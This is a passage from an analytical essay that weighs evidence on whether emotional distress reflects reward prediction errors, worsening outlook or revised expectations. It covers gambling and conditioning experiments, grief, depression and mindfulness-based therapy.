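The amounts at stake affected happiness in the gambling game but, according to Blain and Rutledge, not in the race. This is partly because the experiments were designed differently. Every gamble had even odds, so the probability error was always 0.5 or −0.5, and only the amounts could make one loss worse than another. In the race, the probability error varied from bet to bet.

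Blain and Rutledge propose that happiness follows the errors that help people learn. This fits the race, and they expect that prize size would affect mood in a version where players had to learn how much each car paid. But it doesn't explain the gambles, in which people learned nothing from the errors and the amounts still affected mood.

The difference in payment is probably not a better explanation. Gamblers in the laboratory kept what they won, while everyone in the racing experiment received £10, so a win of 80 points may have felt no more valuable to the racers than a win of 10. But the phone players received no money either, and the size of their wins affected them. The racers also took the points into account, choosing the less likely car more often than not when it offered the better bet.

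Another possibility is that the games made people care about different things. A race has a right answer, and the screen put a red frame around the player's car and crossed it out when it lost. A gamble at known odds has no right answer, so the amount is the obvious measure of how things went. On this explanation, one model fits both games:

happiness = baseline + a × reward error + b × probability error

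where a is large for gambles and b is large for races. The trouble is that the equation doesn't explain why the weights change. Experimenters could test the idea by praising some racers for picking the right car and others for collecting points. If the points mattered only to the second group, what people cared about would determine which errors hurt.

Blain and Rutledge agreed with the reviewers that the result may depend on the design of the game. One reviewer gave the example of a person with plenty of ice cream, whose happiness would surely depend on how much she got to eat.

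### Exam results

Small laboratory prizes may not be a good guide to the disappointments people care about. Villano, Ezie and colleagues (2020) therefore studied emotions in everyday life, in *Temporal dynamics of real-world emotion are more strongly linked to prediction error than outcome*. According to Blain and Rutledge's summary, errors in students' predictions of their exam performance influenced how they felt.

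When two students both score 75, the one who expected 90 is likely to be disappointed and the one who expected 60 is likely to be pleased. The findings support a role for expectations when people have much more at stake than a few pounds.

They don't separate the error from its consequences, though. The first student's final mark will probably be lower than she thought, so her outlook gets worse. She may also decide that she isn't as good at the subject as she believed, which would be a stored revision. Both changes will usually be larger when the error is larger.

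The time course of distress also makes it hard to equate distress with prediction error. A student discovers the gap between her forecast and her actual score once, when she opens the results, but she can feel bad all afternoon. If the size of the error predicts how the feeling develops over the following hours, the error is a good candidate for its cause. But anyone who equates the two would have to say that she makes a new error each time she thinks about the grade, or that the original error somehow continues after she knows her score.

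### A signal that values need updating

The preprint *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* introduces the *value-updating theory of emotions*. In this theory, a signal that a value needs updating, typically a reward prediction error, triggers an emotion.

Despite its name, the value-updating theory differs from the update view because it places the signal before the update. The preprint suggests that updating may resolve an emotion, and that difficulty with updating may underlie many emotional disorders. Suppose a woman learns that a friend has been lying to her. On the update view, thinking less of him is what hurts. On the value-updating theory, she may feel bad because she hasn't yet changed her opinion of him, and changing it could bring relief.

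An earlier experiment seemed to contradict the theory. People made judgements about what they saw, and felt better both when they expected a trial to be easy and when it was easy, but not when it was easier than they had expected. According to the preprint, this is because the earlier analysis left out some errors.

Suppose, for example, that the trials in a block usually score 5 for ease, and a player comes to expect an 8 on the next one. That is already good news, an error of +3 relative to the block. If the trial then scores 7, the error relative to her latest expectation is −1, but the two errors add up to +2. Researchers who counted only the second error would find her happy despite a disappointing result, and might conclude that expectations and outcomes affected her directly.

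The researchers changed the task and accounted for both trial-level and block-level errors and for how the effects of those errors changed over time. With those changes, only reward prediction errors noticeably affected feelings.

The result is a reasonable answer to the earlier study, but it also shows how easily researchers can treat an expectation as an error relative to some other reference point. They would need to fix the reference points in advance, as with the weights in Joffily and Coricelli's theory.

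### Reward, error and the road not taken

*Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues, 2026) tries to compare several explanations by looking at the pattern of effects on people's ratings. Suppose an extra dollar of reward raises a rating by 3 points and an extra dollar of expected reward lowers it by 2. A pure prediction error would have equal and opposite effects, so it accounts for +2 and −2, and the remaining +1 must come from the reward itself. The total size of the effects is 3 + 2 = 5, of which the error accounts for 4 and the reward for 1.

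In the first study, people chose between pairs of abstract pictures that won or lost them up to $5, and also saw what the other picture would have paid. Among the 79 students in the final sample, ratings of how they felt reflected prediction errors, the rewards themselves and comparisons with the other picture's payment. In a second study, people rated how the picture or the result had made them feel.

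| Explanation | Share of effects, study 1 | Share of effects, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 50% | 4% |
| Reward itself | 18% | 71% |
| Comparison with the other choice | 24% | 9% |

Parr and colleagues suggest that the second question drew people's attention to the reward and away from their expectations. The two studies also used different kinds of rewards, so the question may not explain the whole difference. But a drop from 50% to 4% is a good reason for caution about relying on any single study to claim that feelings are errors.

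The comparison with the other choice is difficult to explain on the update view. If a player wins $2 and sees that the other picture would have paid $5, her expected future winnings rise, because she can choose that picture next time. Yet such comparisons made people feel worse. This seems more likely to be because the player is thinking about the extra $3 she could have had than because she has lowered her opinion of her own judgement, which is how a defender of the update view could explain it.

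### The same lesson with a different feeling

The third study, with 421 people, comes closest to changing the prediction error without changing what the player can learn. At the start of each trial, a box on the screen showed a win or a loss of $2. The player then chose a picture and had an equal chance of getting the amount in the box or the picture's own payment, which was −5 cents, nothing or +5 cents.

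Suppose the picture pays 5 cents. If the box contained +$2, the player expected about $1 on average, so her error is about −95 cents. If the box contained −$2, she expected about −$1, so her error is about +$1.05. In both cases, she learns that the picture paid 5 cents.

People felt worse about a picture's payment when the amount in the box was larger, so the error affected feelings even when the payment gave the same evidence about the picture. But the effect was smaller than one would expect if feelings simply tracked the size of the error in dollars. The box could change the error by about $2 and the picture by only 10 cents, yet the picture's payment had about three times the box's standardised effect on ratings. People seem to have cared whether the picture won or lost, in addition to any comparison with the money they might have received.

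People were also somewhat less likely to choose a picture again if its payment had come when the box held a large amount, although the box had nothing to do with the picture. Parr and colleagues conclude that feelings reinforce choices alongside money. If so, the bad feeling contributes to what people learn, as in Joffily and Coricelli's model, rather than being the learning itself.

Another possibility is that a single judgement, that 5 cents is poor compared with $2, changed both the feeling and the later choice. Parr and colleagues count such a judgement as part of the emotional response. That is a reasonable use of the word "emotion", but it means their result doesn't show that the conscious feeling influenced the later choice.

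This study still doesn't separate outlook from prediction error. When a player gets 5 cents instead of $2, she learns nothing about the picture that would explain her disappointment, but her expected winnings for the session fall.

### When there is nothing left to update

Classical conditioning provides a simpler way to separate value from changes in value. A person sees a signal, such as a coloured square, and something good or bad follows, whatever she does. After many pairings, she knows what to expect, so a square that is followed by something good still has a high value but leaves her little to update. Her reaction to the good outcome should weaken as she learns to expect it if feelings depend on updates, but should last if they depend on value.

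The preprint *Affective valence tracks value rather than value updates during classical conditioning* reports three studies in which feelings followed value rather than updates to it. These results are evidence against both the value-updating theory and the update view. They also fit the represented-value view better than they fit a theory in which feelings end once predictions are correct.

More optimistic expectations also led to more positive feelings after the outcome. If feelings followed reward prediction error, the opposite would happen, because the same outcome would be more disappointing to someone who expected more. In the pain experiments by Jepma and colleagues, ratings similarly moved towards what people expected.

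In the dissertation *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, Parr (2026) draws these lines of research together by proposing that a feeling represents how good something is relative to a point of comparison, and that it guides behaviour alongside external rewards. This point of comparison can be an expectation, so prediction errors still matter. But Parr treats valence as the value a person represents, not as that value's effect on learning.

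The conditioning studies and the preprint on value updating directly disagree, perhaps partly because their tasks differ. Someone judging her performance on a series of trials has to decide whether she is doing better or worse than usual, while someone watching a signal and an outcome has less reason to compare them with anything. The wording of the question could also matter, since it may have greatly changed the results in Parr and colleagues' studies.

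### Being wrong about how one will feel

People can also predict their own feelings. Heffner, Son and FeldmanHall (2021), in *Emotion prediction errors guide socially adaptive behaviour*, studied errors in these predictions using games where one player divides money and the other can respond to an unfair division. If a player expects an offer to feel like −2 and it feels like −6, her *emotion prediction error* is −4. Heffner and colleagues found that such errors influence whether people punish or forgive their partner.

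In an emotion prediction error, as in Carruthers's account of learning, the feeling comes before the error, so these errors can't be what all feelings consist of. They might still add to what a person feels, since expecting to feel calm and finding oneself furious could be upsetting in its own right.

Heffner, Frömer and colleagues (2025) then used EEG to look for separate brain signals of reward and emotion prediction errors while people learned about others (*Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*). Errors about how pleasant an experience would be were associated with the P3b, a part of the P300 response. In a comment on the study, *Emotion and prediction errors*, Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues (2025) point out that only the size of these errors, not their direction, predicted the P3b when the analysis included both. The P3b, like the response in the front of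 the insula, is therefore a poor candidate for distress.

Vollberg and colleagues also question whether the error is what changes behaviour. The money a person received and the reward error both predicted what people did when the analysis included both, but when it included the feeling and the emotion error, only the feeling predicted behaviour. One explanation is that people's reports of their feelings already include their disappointment. If a player expected a fair offer and receives an unfair one, the −6 she reports may be partly a reaction to its being unexpected, in which case adding the emotion error would not improve the prediction.

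The same problem affects every experiment that tries to subtract an expectation from a rating, because the person's expectations already influence how they rate the outcome. If expecting a pleasant result makes it feel better, as in the conditioning studies, and expecting a large reward makes a small one feel worse, a single rating can include both effects.

### Surprise and revision in the brain

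Like the study by Schwartenbeck and colleagues, other brain imaging studies separate surprise from revision more cleanly than the mood experiments do. O'Reilly and colleagues (2013) had people look towards targets that appeared on a screen. Some unexpected targets gave people reason to change their expectations about where later ones would appear, while others were one-off exceptions. Revision was associated with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, and surprise with activity in part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. Nour and colleagues (2018) found that areas rich in dopamine responded when people updated their beliefs, but not to surprise alone.

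Neither experiment related these responses to how people felt from moment to moment. People have little reason to feel happy or upset about learning where a dot will appear next, whichever brain region is involved.

### The experiment nobody has done

These experiments only partly separate error, outlook and stored revision. In the gambles, people had nothing to learn, but their errors and outlook changed together. In the race, their learning rates changed, but their bets still affected their expected score. A better experiment would vary each of the three while holding the other two constant, and have people report how they felt at every step.

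Fruit juice would be a better reward than money, because thirsty volunteers can enjoy it immediately. Suppose a volunteer has learned that a machine always gives her 4 sips, and that she will get a further ration at the end. The experimenters could then arrange four kinds of event:

| Event | Sips now, against expectation | Change in expected later sips | Stored revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine jams once and gives 1 sip | −3 | 0 | 0 |
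| An unlucky card removes 3 sips from the final ration | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| She learns that another machine, which she will never use again, now gives 1 sip instead of 4 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 sips of the final ration arrive early | +3 | −3 | 0 |

If distress is a negative reward prediction error, the jam and the card should feel equally bad, and the early sips should feel neutral. If distress is a worse outlook, the card and the early sips should feel bad but the jam should not. If distress is a stored revision, only the news about the other machine should feel bad. If distress is mismatch of any kind, all four should feel unpleasant at first, because the volunteer expected none of them.

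The volunteers would have to believe the explanations. Someone who suspects that the machine will jam again has revised her expectations, so the jam would no longer be an error without a revision. The experimenters could check by asking her how many sips she expects from each machine, and asking again the next day to see whether any revision lasted. Heimer, Kron and Hertz, in *Temporal dynamics of the semantic versus affective representations of valence*, distinguish what people know about a thing's value from how it makes them feel. The experiment would need to measure both, since a volunteer can know that a machine has become worse without minding.

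A volunteer could report her feelings continuously by turning a dial, because ratings taken only after every two or three events would mix the events' effects together. With a forgetting factor of 0.61, an event two steps back still has 37% of the effect of the latest one. Some volunteers could do the whole experiment without being asked about their forecasts, in case thinking about a forecast changes the feeling.

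An experiment using only juice wouldn't test the represented-value view. Testing it would require a laboratory version of the toothache, such as steady, harmless but unpleasant heat on the arm, at exactly the strength and for exactly the time the volunteers had learned to expect. If they still turned the dial towards "unpleasant", their response couldn't be explained by an error in their forecasts, a worse outlook or a stored revision.

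## Whether distress ends once expectations have been revised

When a bridge closes for good, a man's drive to work goes from 20 minutes to 50. On the first morning he allows 20 minutes and is wrong by 30. Every evening he raises his estimate by a fixed fraction of that day's error, until he leaves home at the right time. The table compares correcting half of each error with correcting nine tenths.

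| Day | Error, learning rate 0.5 | Revision, learning rate 0.5 | Error, learning rate 0.9 | Revision, learning rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 15 | 30 | 27 |
| 2 | 15 | 7.5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total over all days | 60 | 30 | 33 | 30 |

If distress is the error, the first day is equally bad at either learning rate, but the fast learner suffers less overall. If distress is the stored revision, the fast learner has a worse first day and almost no distress after it. The total is the same at either rate, because he has to revise his expectation by 30 minutes in all. If distress is a worsening outlook, most of it comes when he reads that the bridge will never reopen. All three views imply that he will stop minding the drive once he fully expects it. On the represented-value view, he could keep minding it while he still sees 50 minutes in a car as a bad way to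 start the day.

People get used to many things, including pleasures. One reader of Sturgeon's post pointed out that enjoyment fades with familiarity just as annoyance does, so shrinking error seems to make feelings more neutral rather than more pleasant. This counts against the claim that every mismatch hurts a little. If that claim were true, a new sofa should become slightly more enjoyable as its owner learns what it is like to sit on.

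### Expecting someone who has died

Sturgeon attributes grief to repeated prediction errors. When a close relative dies, the error recurs each time you would normally expect something good from that person. On this account, that is why particular places hurt, and grief takes so long because expectations have to change in many parts of the model.

Suppose a widow expected her husband's company to be worth 10 at dinner and 10 at Christmas, and each occasion without him corrects a tenth of the remaining error in her expectation for that kind of occasion. After 22 dinners, she expects less than 1 at dinner, but she needs 22 Christmases to get as far with Christmas. This example is too simple, because some of what she learns at dinner will carry over to the holidays. But it fits the common experience that anniversaries still hurt long after ordinary evenings have become bearable.

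O'Connor and Seeley (2021), in *Grieving as a Form of Learning*, propose that two kinds of knowledge conflict in grief. One is general knowledge, built up over years, that the loved one will always exist, and the other is memory of particular events, such as a phone call from the hospital. According to *The Grieving Brain*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of O'Connor's book, couples could not go off to separate jobs every morning without the first kind, a deep belief that they will be together again in the evening. When one of them is missing, this belief motivates the other to go and look. So a widow can know from the first evening that her husband has died and still feel that he is about to walk through the door.

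*What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?* compares the process to moving to a country where people drive on the other side of the road. A new arrival knows the rule at once but needs much longer to change his habits. This explains slow grief better than a single expectation that falls a little each evening, because one part of the model can be right while another is still wrong.

A conflict between two beliefs doesn't hurt by itself, though. Someone who knows that a stick half under water is straight still sees it as bent, and this doesn't distress her. The widow's conflict is painful because it concerns someone she loved.

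O'Connor and Seeley draw on research with animals as well as people. Prairie voles, small rodents that form lifelong pairs, appear stressed for some time after losing a partner, but can eventually form new bonds. In Axios' *How the brain changes when we grieve* (2023), the neuroscientist Zoe Donaldson says many of the brain changes involved in forming the original bond fade before a new bond forms, though not completely. Her group is studying how memories of a partner might separate from yearning. If they can, an animal could stop pining without forgetting its partner. The value of the memory, or the urge to search, would change instead.

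The human evidence is less direct. *metrics of adaptation after loss*, a presentation on the neuroscience of grief, describes a 2003 experiment in which bereaved people saw words connected with the death and pictures of the person who had died. The words and the pictures engaged separate brain regions, as one might expect if memory of the death and attachment to the person are separate. The presentation also offers the hypothesis that activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, falls as people learn that the person is really gone. Confirming this would require following the same people over time, because high activity might instead be a lasting difference between individuals that existed before the loss.

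*The nature of grief* raises a more basic objection to such experiments. They measured very brief reactions to photographs and words, but grief lasts months or years. The brain regions that responded are also active in other emotions and in recalling emotional memories. The scans may therefore show a pang that also occurs in homesickness, which would reveal little about why grief lasts.

### Learning by remembering

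Grieving people also go over their memories when nothing has reminded them of the loss. Dulberg, Dubey and Cohen, in *Adapting to loss*, model this as memory replay in reinforcement learning. They suggest that grief may serve to maximise future reward, because the painful remembering helps a learner recover by giving up old habits and finding other sources of reward.

Replaying a memory with its old value would have the opposite effect, since the learner would keep going back to a café where nobody is waiting. The replay has to attach a new value to the memory. *Adapting to Loss* (2025), the published version of the model, lists this among its topics as "reward relabeling". Suppose a visit to the café has a stored value of 10 and the learning rate is 0.1. If each replay gives the visit a value of 0, the first error is −10, and it takes 22 replays for the stored value to fall below 1. If each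 replay gives it a painful value of −10 instead, the first error is −20, but the stored value falls below 1 after six replays. The errors add up to about −90 in the first case and −94 in the second.

In this example, sharper grief is shorter and adds up to about the same total. That would make sense for an animal that has to find another mate before the season ends. The learner should also stop after six replays, because more would make the café seem worse than it is. *Adapting to Loss* uses simulations to look for the best settings of this kind and to explain differences in how people's grief develops. Those differences are large. Malgaroli, Maccallum and Bonanno (2021), in *Machine yearning*, review research that groups bereaved people by how their symptoms change over time, and stress that both outcomes and symptom patterns vary widely.

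The model doesn't require the relabelling to feel like anything, so it explains why pain might be useful without showing that pain is a prediction error. It also doesn't cover a common way for grief to end. Twenty years after her husband's death, a woman sets one place at the table without thinking about it. She has no habit left to unlearn and would be astonished if he came in, but she is still sad when she talks about him because she thinks it was terrible that he died at forty. Her earlier yearning may have been prediction error or the revision of her expectations, but this sadness seems to be neither.

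### A smaller reward

Researchers can follow this kind of adjustment more closely in animals by reducing a reward. In 1942 Leo Crespi reported that rats trained to run for 256 small pellets of food, and then given 16, ran more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. Rats used to a 32% sugar solution also drink less of a 4% solution than rats that have never had anything sweeter, but they usually catch up within several days.

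Both groups of Crespi's rats received 16 pellets, so the value of the food can't explain why they behaved differently. This is good evidence that a comparison with past rewards matters. The timing also fits a prediction-error theory, since the effect begins when the reward is smaller than expected and disappears as the animals learn what to expect. However, Davies and colleagues didn't find the effect in chickens in 2015, and Tan and colleagues didn't find it in zebrafish in 2020.

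Something similar happens with good surprises in pigeons. They often show no preference between a source that gives food every time and one that gives it half the time, and some prefer the second. One explanation is that a pigeon never fully expects food from the unreliable source, so each delivery is better than expected. When experimenters raised that source's reliability to 75%, making each delivery less surprising, the preference for it weakened.

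The rats' recovery from a smaller reward doesn't prove that their distress has ended. They return to the level of animals that always had a small reward, but those animals may not be comfortable either. A rat given too little food to live on would soon come to expect that ration and would still be hungry. Running and drinking are also behaviour, not feelings. After repeated shocks that they can't escape, some animals stop trying to get away. An observer could mistake this *learned helplessness* for getting used to the shocks, but a helpless animal may still find them aversive and have only stopped acting as though it could do anything about them.

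Expectations can also last too long. After a single severe stress, rats kept freezing more than 20% of the time in a place where they had once received shocks, for up to ten days after the shocks stopped, compared with less than four days for unstressed rats. If the freezing reflects fear, the stressed rats were afraid for longer because they revised their expectations more slowly, and each missing shock was better than they expected. Neither a theory that identifies distress with stored revision nor one that identifies it with a worse-than-expected outcome can explain that fear.

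### Depression and low expectations

Sturgeon describes chronic suffering as expecting something good and repeatedly getting less. For example, a person pushes others away to protect himself and ends up lonely. He never sees evidence that behaving differently would turn out better, so his expectations don't change. But many people with depression already expect little from others, themselves and the future. They don't feel better than optimists, as we would expect if low expectations protected them from disappointment.

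*Mood as Representation of Momentum* treats mood as the cumulative impact of unexpected outcomes. On this theory, a run of bad surprises lowers someone's mood. But it should stay low only if the bad surprises continue, and pessimists have fewer of them than other people because they already expect bad outcomes.

Depressed people may react more strongly to disappointments or take longer to get over them. Rutledge, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors*, tested this with the gambling game from the earlier happiness experiments. In the laboratory, reward prediction errors affected happiness to a similar degree in 54 people with depression and 20 without it (P = .67 for the difference). The forgetting factor was also similar in the two groups and averaged 0.34, so a loss three gambles ago had about 4% of the effect of a new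 one.

People with worse symptoms had a lower baseline, the part of the happiness equation that doesn't depend on recent events in the game (ρ = −0.54 on one questionnaire and −0.50 on a clinical scale). The same was true of 1,833 people who played on their phones (ρ = −0.30). Among the phone players, prediction errors had a slightly larger effect on people with worse symptoms, but the correlation was only 0.05.

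These results make it unlikely that depression is mainly an exaggerated reaction to small disappointments. They don't rule out prediction error as the source of the low baseline, because a player could already have a large, constant error about her marriage or her health. The laboratory study also left out the more severe forms of depression, and its small losses of money may be a poor guide to how someone recovers from losing a job.

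In a separate experiment, 32 of the depressed participants and the 20 controls chose between lotteries in a scanner, a task that required no learning. The ventral striatum's response to reward prediction errors didn't differ reliably between the groups. *Characterizing anhedonia*, a review of brain imaging in depression, lists several studies that found weaker error signals, including one with 15 patients and 18 controls, but those tasks required learning. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that in moderate depression the dopamine error signal is intact, and that the problem lies downstream, where the signal should change beliefs.

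That suggestion fits experiments on good news. According to *Are depressive symptoms linked to a reduced pupillary response*, work by Kube and colleagues shows that people with depressive symptoms tend to keep their negative expectations after positive experiences that contradict them. The difficulty seems specific to good news, since depressive symptoms appear unrelated to how people take in bad news. In 2021 Kube and Rozenkrantz described three ways it could arise. A person may give her existing belief too much weight, interpret the new evidence as confirming that belief, or decide afterwards that the evidence doesn't count.

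Suppose a student expects a weekly evening with friends to be worth 2, and it is worth 6. If feelings are reward errors and she never revises her expectation, she should be pleasantly surprised by 4 every week, like Daswani and Leike's agent that stays happy because it can't learn. The obvious explanation for why she isn't is that she discounts the evening as it happens, deciding that her friends are only being polite, so the error never reaches 4. This explains why good events do so little for her. But it doesn't explain why she is miserable on an ordinary day, because discounting only removes good surprises and her misery would require bad ones.

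*Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* describes depression as an attractor, a state that a system returns to after a disturbance, as a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Good news pushes the ball up the side but not over the rim. This helps explain why pessimism is stable, but not why the depressed state is unpleasant, since a stable and accurate model is what a mind that only wanted to avoid error would seek.

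Theorists who want to keep error central to depression look for it at higher levels of the brain's hierarchy. Manjaly and Iglesias (2020), in *A Computational Theory of Mindfulness Based Cognitive Therapy*, discuss the proposal that the brain monitors how well it is keeping error down overall. If error at the top of the hierarchy stays high, the brain infers that it has lost control, as in learned helplessness. Other predictive accounts emphasise action: a person who no longer expects her actions to work does less, which would link her fatigue and withdrawal to her feeling that everything worthwhile has become impossible. On these accounts, she suffers because some of her expectations never fell, such as the expectation of being close to other people. That is plausible, but it again attributes distress to a standing demand rather than a forecast.

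Some pessimism may not need correcting. *Anticipating and Enacting Worlds* points out that distances look greater to depressed people, and argues that this isn't a mistake, because people with little energy will find those distances harder to cover. It also imagines a district where 10% of the dogs are rabid. Someone who runs from every dog never catches rabies, and her fear persists even though she is wrong about nine dogs in ten. If cases like hers are common, lasting distress doesn't always indicate a failure to learn, and it can continue even when a person's forecasts are accurate.

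### Craving and aversion

Buddhist teaching offers a different reason why distress lasts. In the traditional account that Sturgeon gives, an event produces a sensation in the body, and the mind reacts to it with craving (wanting what isn't the case) or aversion (not wanting what is), which leads to suffering. *Vipassana*, or insight meditation, aims at freedom from *dukkha*, translated as suffering or discontent. The meditator learns to observe the sensation with *equanimity*, without craving or aversion.

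Sturgeon translates this into active inference by treating craving and aversion as mental acts that produce predictions of a world different from the actual one. A meditator may correctly predict the pain in her back, but whenever she longs for it to stop, she also pictures a back that doesn't hurt, and the difference between that picture and what she feels creates an error. If she stops picturing a painless back, the error goes away even though the pain doesn't. This would explain how someone can suffer from a toothache that she predicts perfectly.

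The explanation depends on counting what she pictures as a prediction. People often picture false things without suffering. A clerk who imagines a beach during a dull meeting pictures something very different from the room he is in, and he enjoys it. He would suffer if he couldn't bear not being at the beach. So daydreaming differs from craving in how much he wants the imagined world, and calling the image a prediction was supposed to explain that wanting.

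Sturgeon also reports that, on long retreats, a painful spot observed for long enough became smaller and more intense, then broke up into many tiny vibrations, after which the knot of pain was gone. Sturgeon suggests that the meditator's model had become so well calibrated to the sensation that no error remained. But a patient who has had the same toothache all weekend also has a well-calibrated model, and her tooth still hurts. If the report is accurate, equanimity is a better explanation, or the close attention may have changed the sensation itself.

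The commenter who defended the mismatch view made a similar claim about the *jhanas*, a series of states of deep absorption in meditation. The first few are blissful, which the commenter attributed to the brain's reward circuitry. In the commenter's account, attention withdraws from more and more of the world model in the later states, until the last has no prediction error at all. The early bliss then seems, by comparison, to have contained a subtle discomfort. This comparison might at least make a hidden discomfort noticeable. However, preferring a calm state to an exciting one doesn't show that the excitement contained distress, just as preferring sleep to a party at two in the morning doesn't show that the party was unpleasant.

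### Updates that hurt and updates that heal

Sturgeon defines suffering as the state that arises from updating one's model towards a worse future, but also holds that experienced meditators suffer less because they update faster and bring their models into line with reality. These claims are in tension because, if suffering arises from updating, it is odd that faster updating would reduce it.

One solution is to separate revising a forecast from giving up a demand. Suppose a pianist injures her hand and a surgeon tells her she will never perform again. She believes the surgeon and updates her forecast at once, which hurts. For years she still feels that she ought to be on stage. She finds relief when she makes a second update and stops measuring her life against a concert career.

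This fits the case well, but Sturgeon can't adopt it without a change, because the post describes preferences as fixed by biology. A concert career would have to count as part of the pianist's model of how to be content, which can change, while her preference for being content stays the same. That works for careers but much less well for back pain, since the preference for an undamaged body is as basic as any.

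Giving up a demand can also leave a person worse off. Someone with severe depression may no longer ask anything of her life and still be in distress. She and the meditator could have the same forecasts and act on equally few demands, yet he finds the situation tolerable while she finds it hopeless. This suggests that distress depends on what a person represents as bad, as well as on what she expects or insists on.

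Adding up distress over time also removes the tension, but only if distress comes from the mismatch. The man with the longer drive accumulated 60 minutes of error when he learned slowly and 33 when he learned quickly, so on this view faster updating would spare a meditator a good deal of distress. But his revisions totaled 30 minutes either way. Sturgeon's definition places suffering in the revision, so on that definition faster updating only compresses the same amount of suffering into less time.

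Even on the mismatch view, the result depends on how meditation speeds up learning. Manjaly and Iglesias propose that paying attention to sensations raises their precision, so that errors produce larger revisions. With a prior precision of 3 and an input precision of 1, the rule in the restaurant example corrects a quarter of each error. If attention raises the input precision to 9, the rule corrects three quarters. If the first error is 8 and both precisions stay constant, the errors add up to 32 without attention and about 10.7 with it. But if an error hurts in proportion to its precision, we multiply these totals by 1 and 9 respectively. The inattentive person's distress is then 32, and the meditator's is 96, most of it in the first moment.

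So if the mismatch view weights errors by precision, as in the case of the dripping tap, this kind of attention should make distress worse. Reports that it helps are evidence against that version of the view, or against the idea that the attention works by raising sensory precision.

A third possibility is that only resistance to the revision hurts. This is close to the value-updating theory, on which a bad feeling may persist until the person updates. Sturgeon remarks that updating a belief can be painful because it means experiencing the error instead of forcing the evidence to fit. The widow who half expects her husband at the door seems to be suffering from a revision that she can't complete. But the pianist accepted her surgeon's news immediately, and it was still the worst moment of her life. Resistance can also be comfortable. A shopkeeper who refuses to believe that his business is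 failing can feel fine until the bank calls, though he may suffer more later.

A simpler answer also leaves Sturgeon's definition unchanged. In Vipassana, the meditator repeatedly notices that a pain she took to be solid fades without her doing anything, an insight the tradition calls *anicca*, or impermanence. Someone who learns that her pains pass expects fewer bad experiences, which is a joyful update by Sturgeon's definition. The meditator who recovers quickly from an insult might do so because she no longer expects to feel insulted all week. This can't be the whole explanation, since impermanence is bad news about pleasures, and a patient with an incurable pain would be wrong to expect relief. But it covers many ordinary cases, and the tension seems to come from treating all revisions alike when only some make the future look worse.

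### What trials of mindfulness can show

*Mindfulness-based cognitive therapy* is an eight-week course that combines meditation with elements of cognitive therapy. Psychologists developed it for people who have recovered from repeated episodes of depression and are at risk of another. According to the theory behind it, relapse results from *cognitive reactivity*, a tendency for a small drop in mood to set off a large amount of negative thinking. Patients then treat their sadness like a practical problem. They compare how they feel with how they want to feel, look for a way to close the gap, and check whether it has closed. When nothing they can do will close it, the checking turns into rumination.

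The course teaches people to notice this and let sensations be as they are. Unlike ordinary cognitive therapy, it doesn't try to change the content of negative thoughts. A patient who thinks "I always fail" practises seeing the thought as an event in her mind that will pass. Manjaly and Iglesias suggest that precise attention to sensations could lead to this. If she notices her perceptions changing from moment to moment, she may eventually recognise that beliefs she took to be fixed facts about herself can change too.

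Several randomised trials and meta-analyses have found that the course reduces relapse in people with a history of repeated depression. This is evidence that the course helps, but it doesn't show why. The course includes education about depression as well as meditation, so a patient might stay well because she recognises the early signs of an episode and gets help. The trials also count relapses over months, whereas theories of error and revision concern what people feel from one moment to the next. Manjaly and Iglesias offer their computational account as a theory to test, and they report no test of it.

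A test would have to measure how the same people learn and feel before and after the course. Experimenters could use a game in which rewards suddenly get smaller, estimate from people's choices how fast they adjust, and ask them repeatedly how they feel. If mindfulness works by helping people revise their expectations faster, those whose learning rates rise most should recover fastest from the drop. If it instead makes people less demanding, they could mind the drop less without learning any faster.

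For grief, the evidence is only a correlation. *Grief, Mindfulness and Neural Predictors of Improvement in Family Dementia Caregivers* reports that more mindful carers of relatives with dementia grieved less, and suggests that therapies that increase mindfulness might help them. Mindfulness may ease their grief, but carers who are grieving less may also simply find it easier to attend calmly to the present. These carers also grieve before the death, as the illness progresses and the losses accumulate, so after adjusting to one loss they may soon face another.
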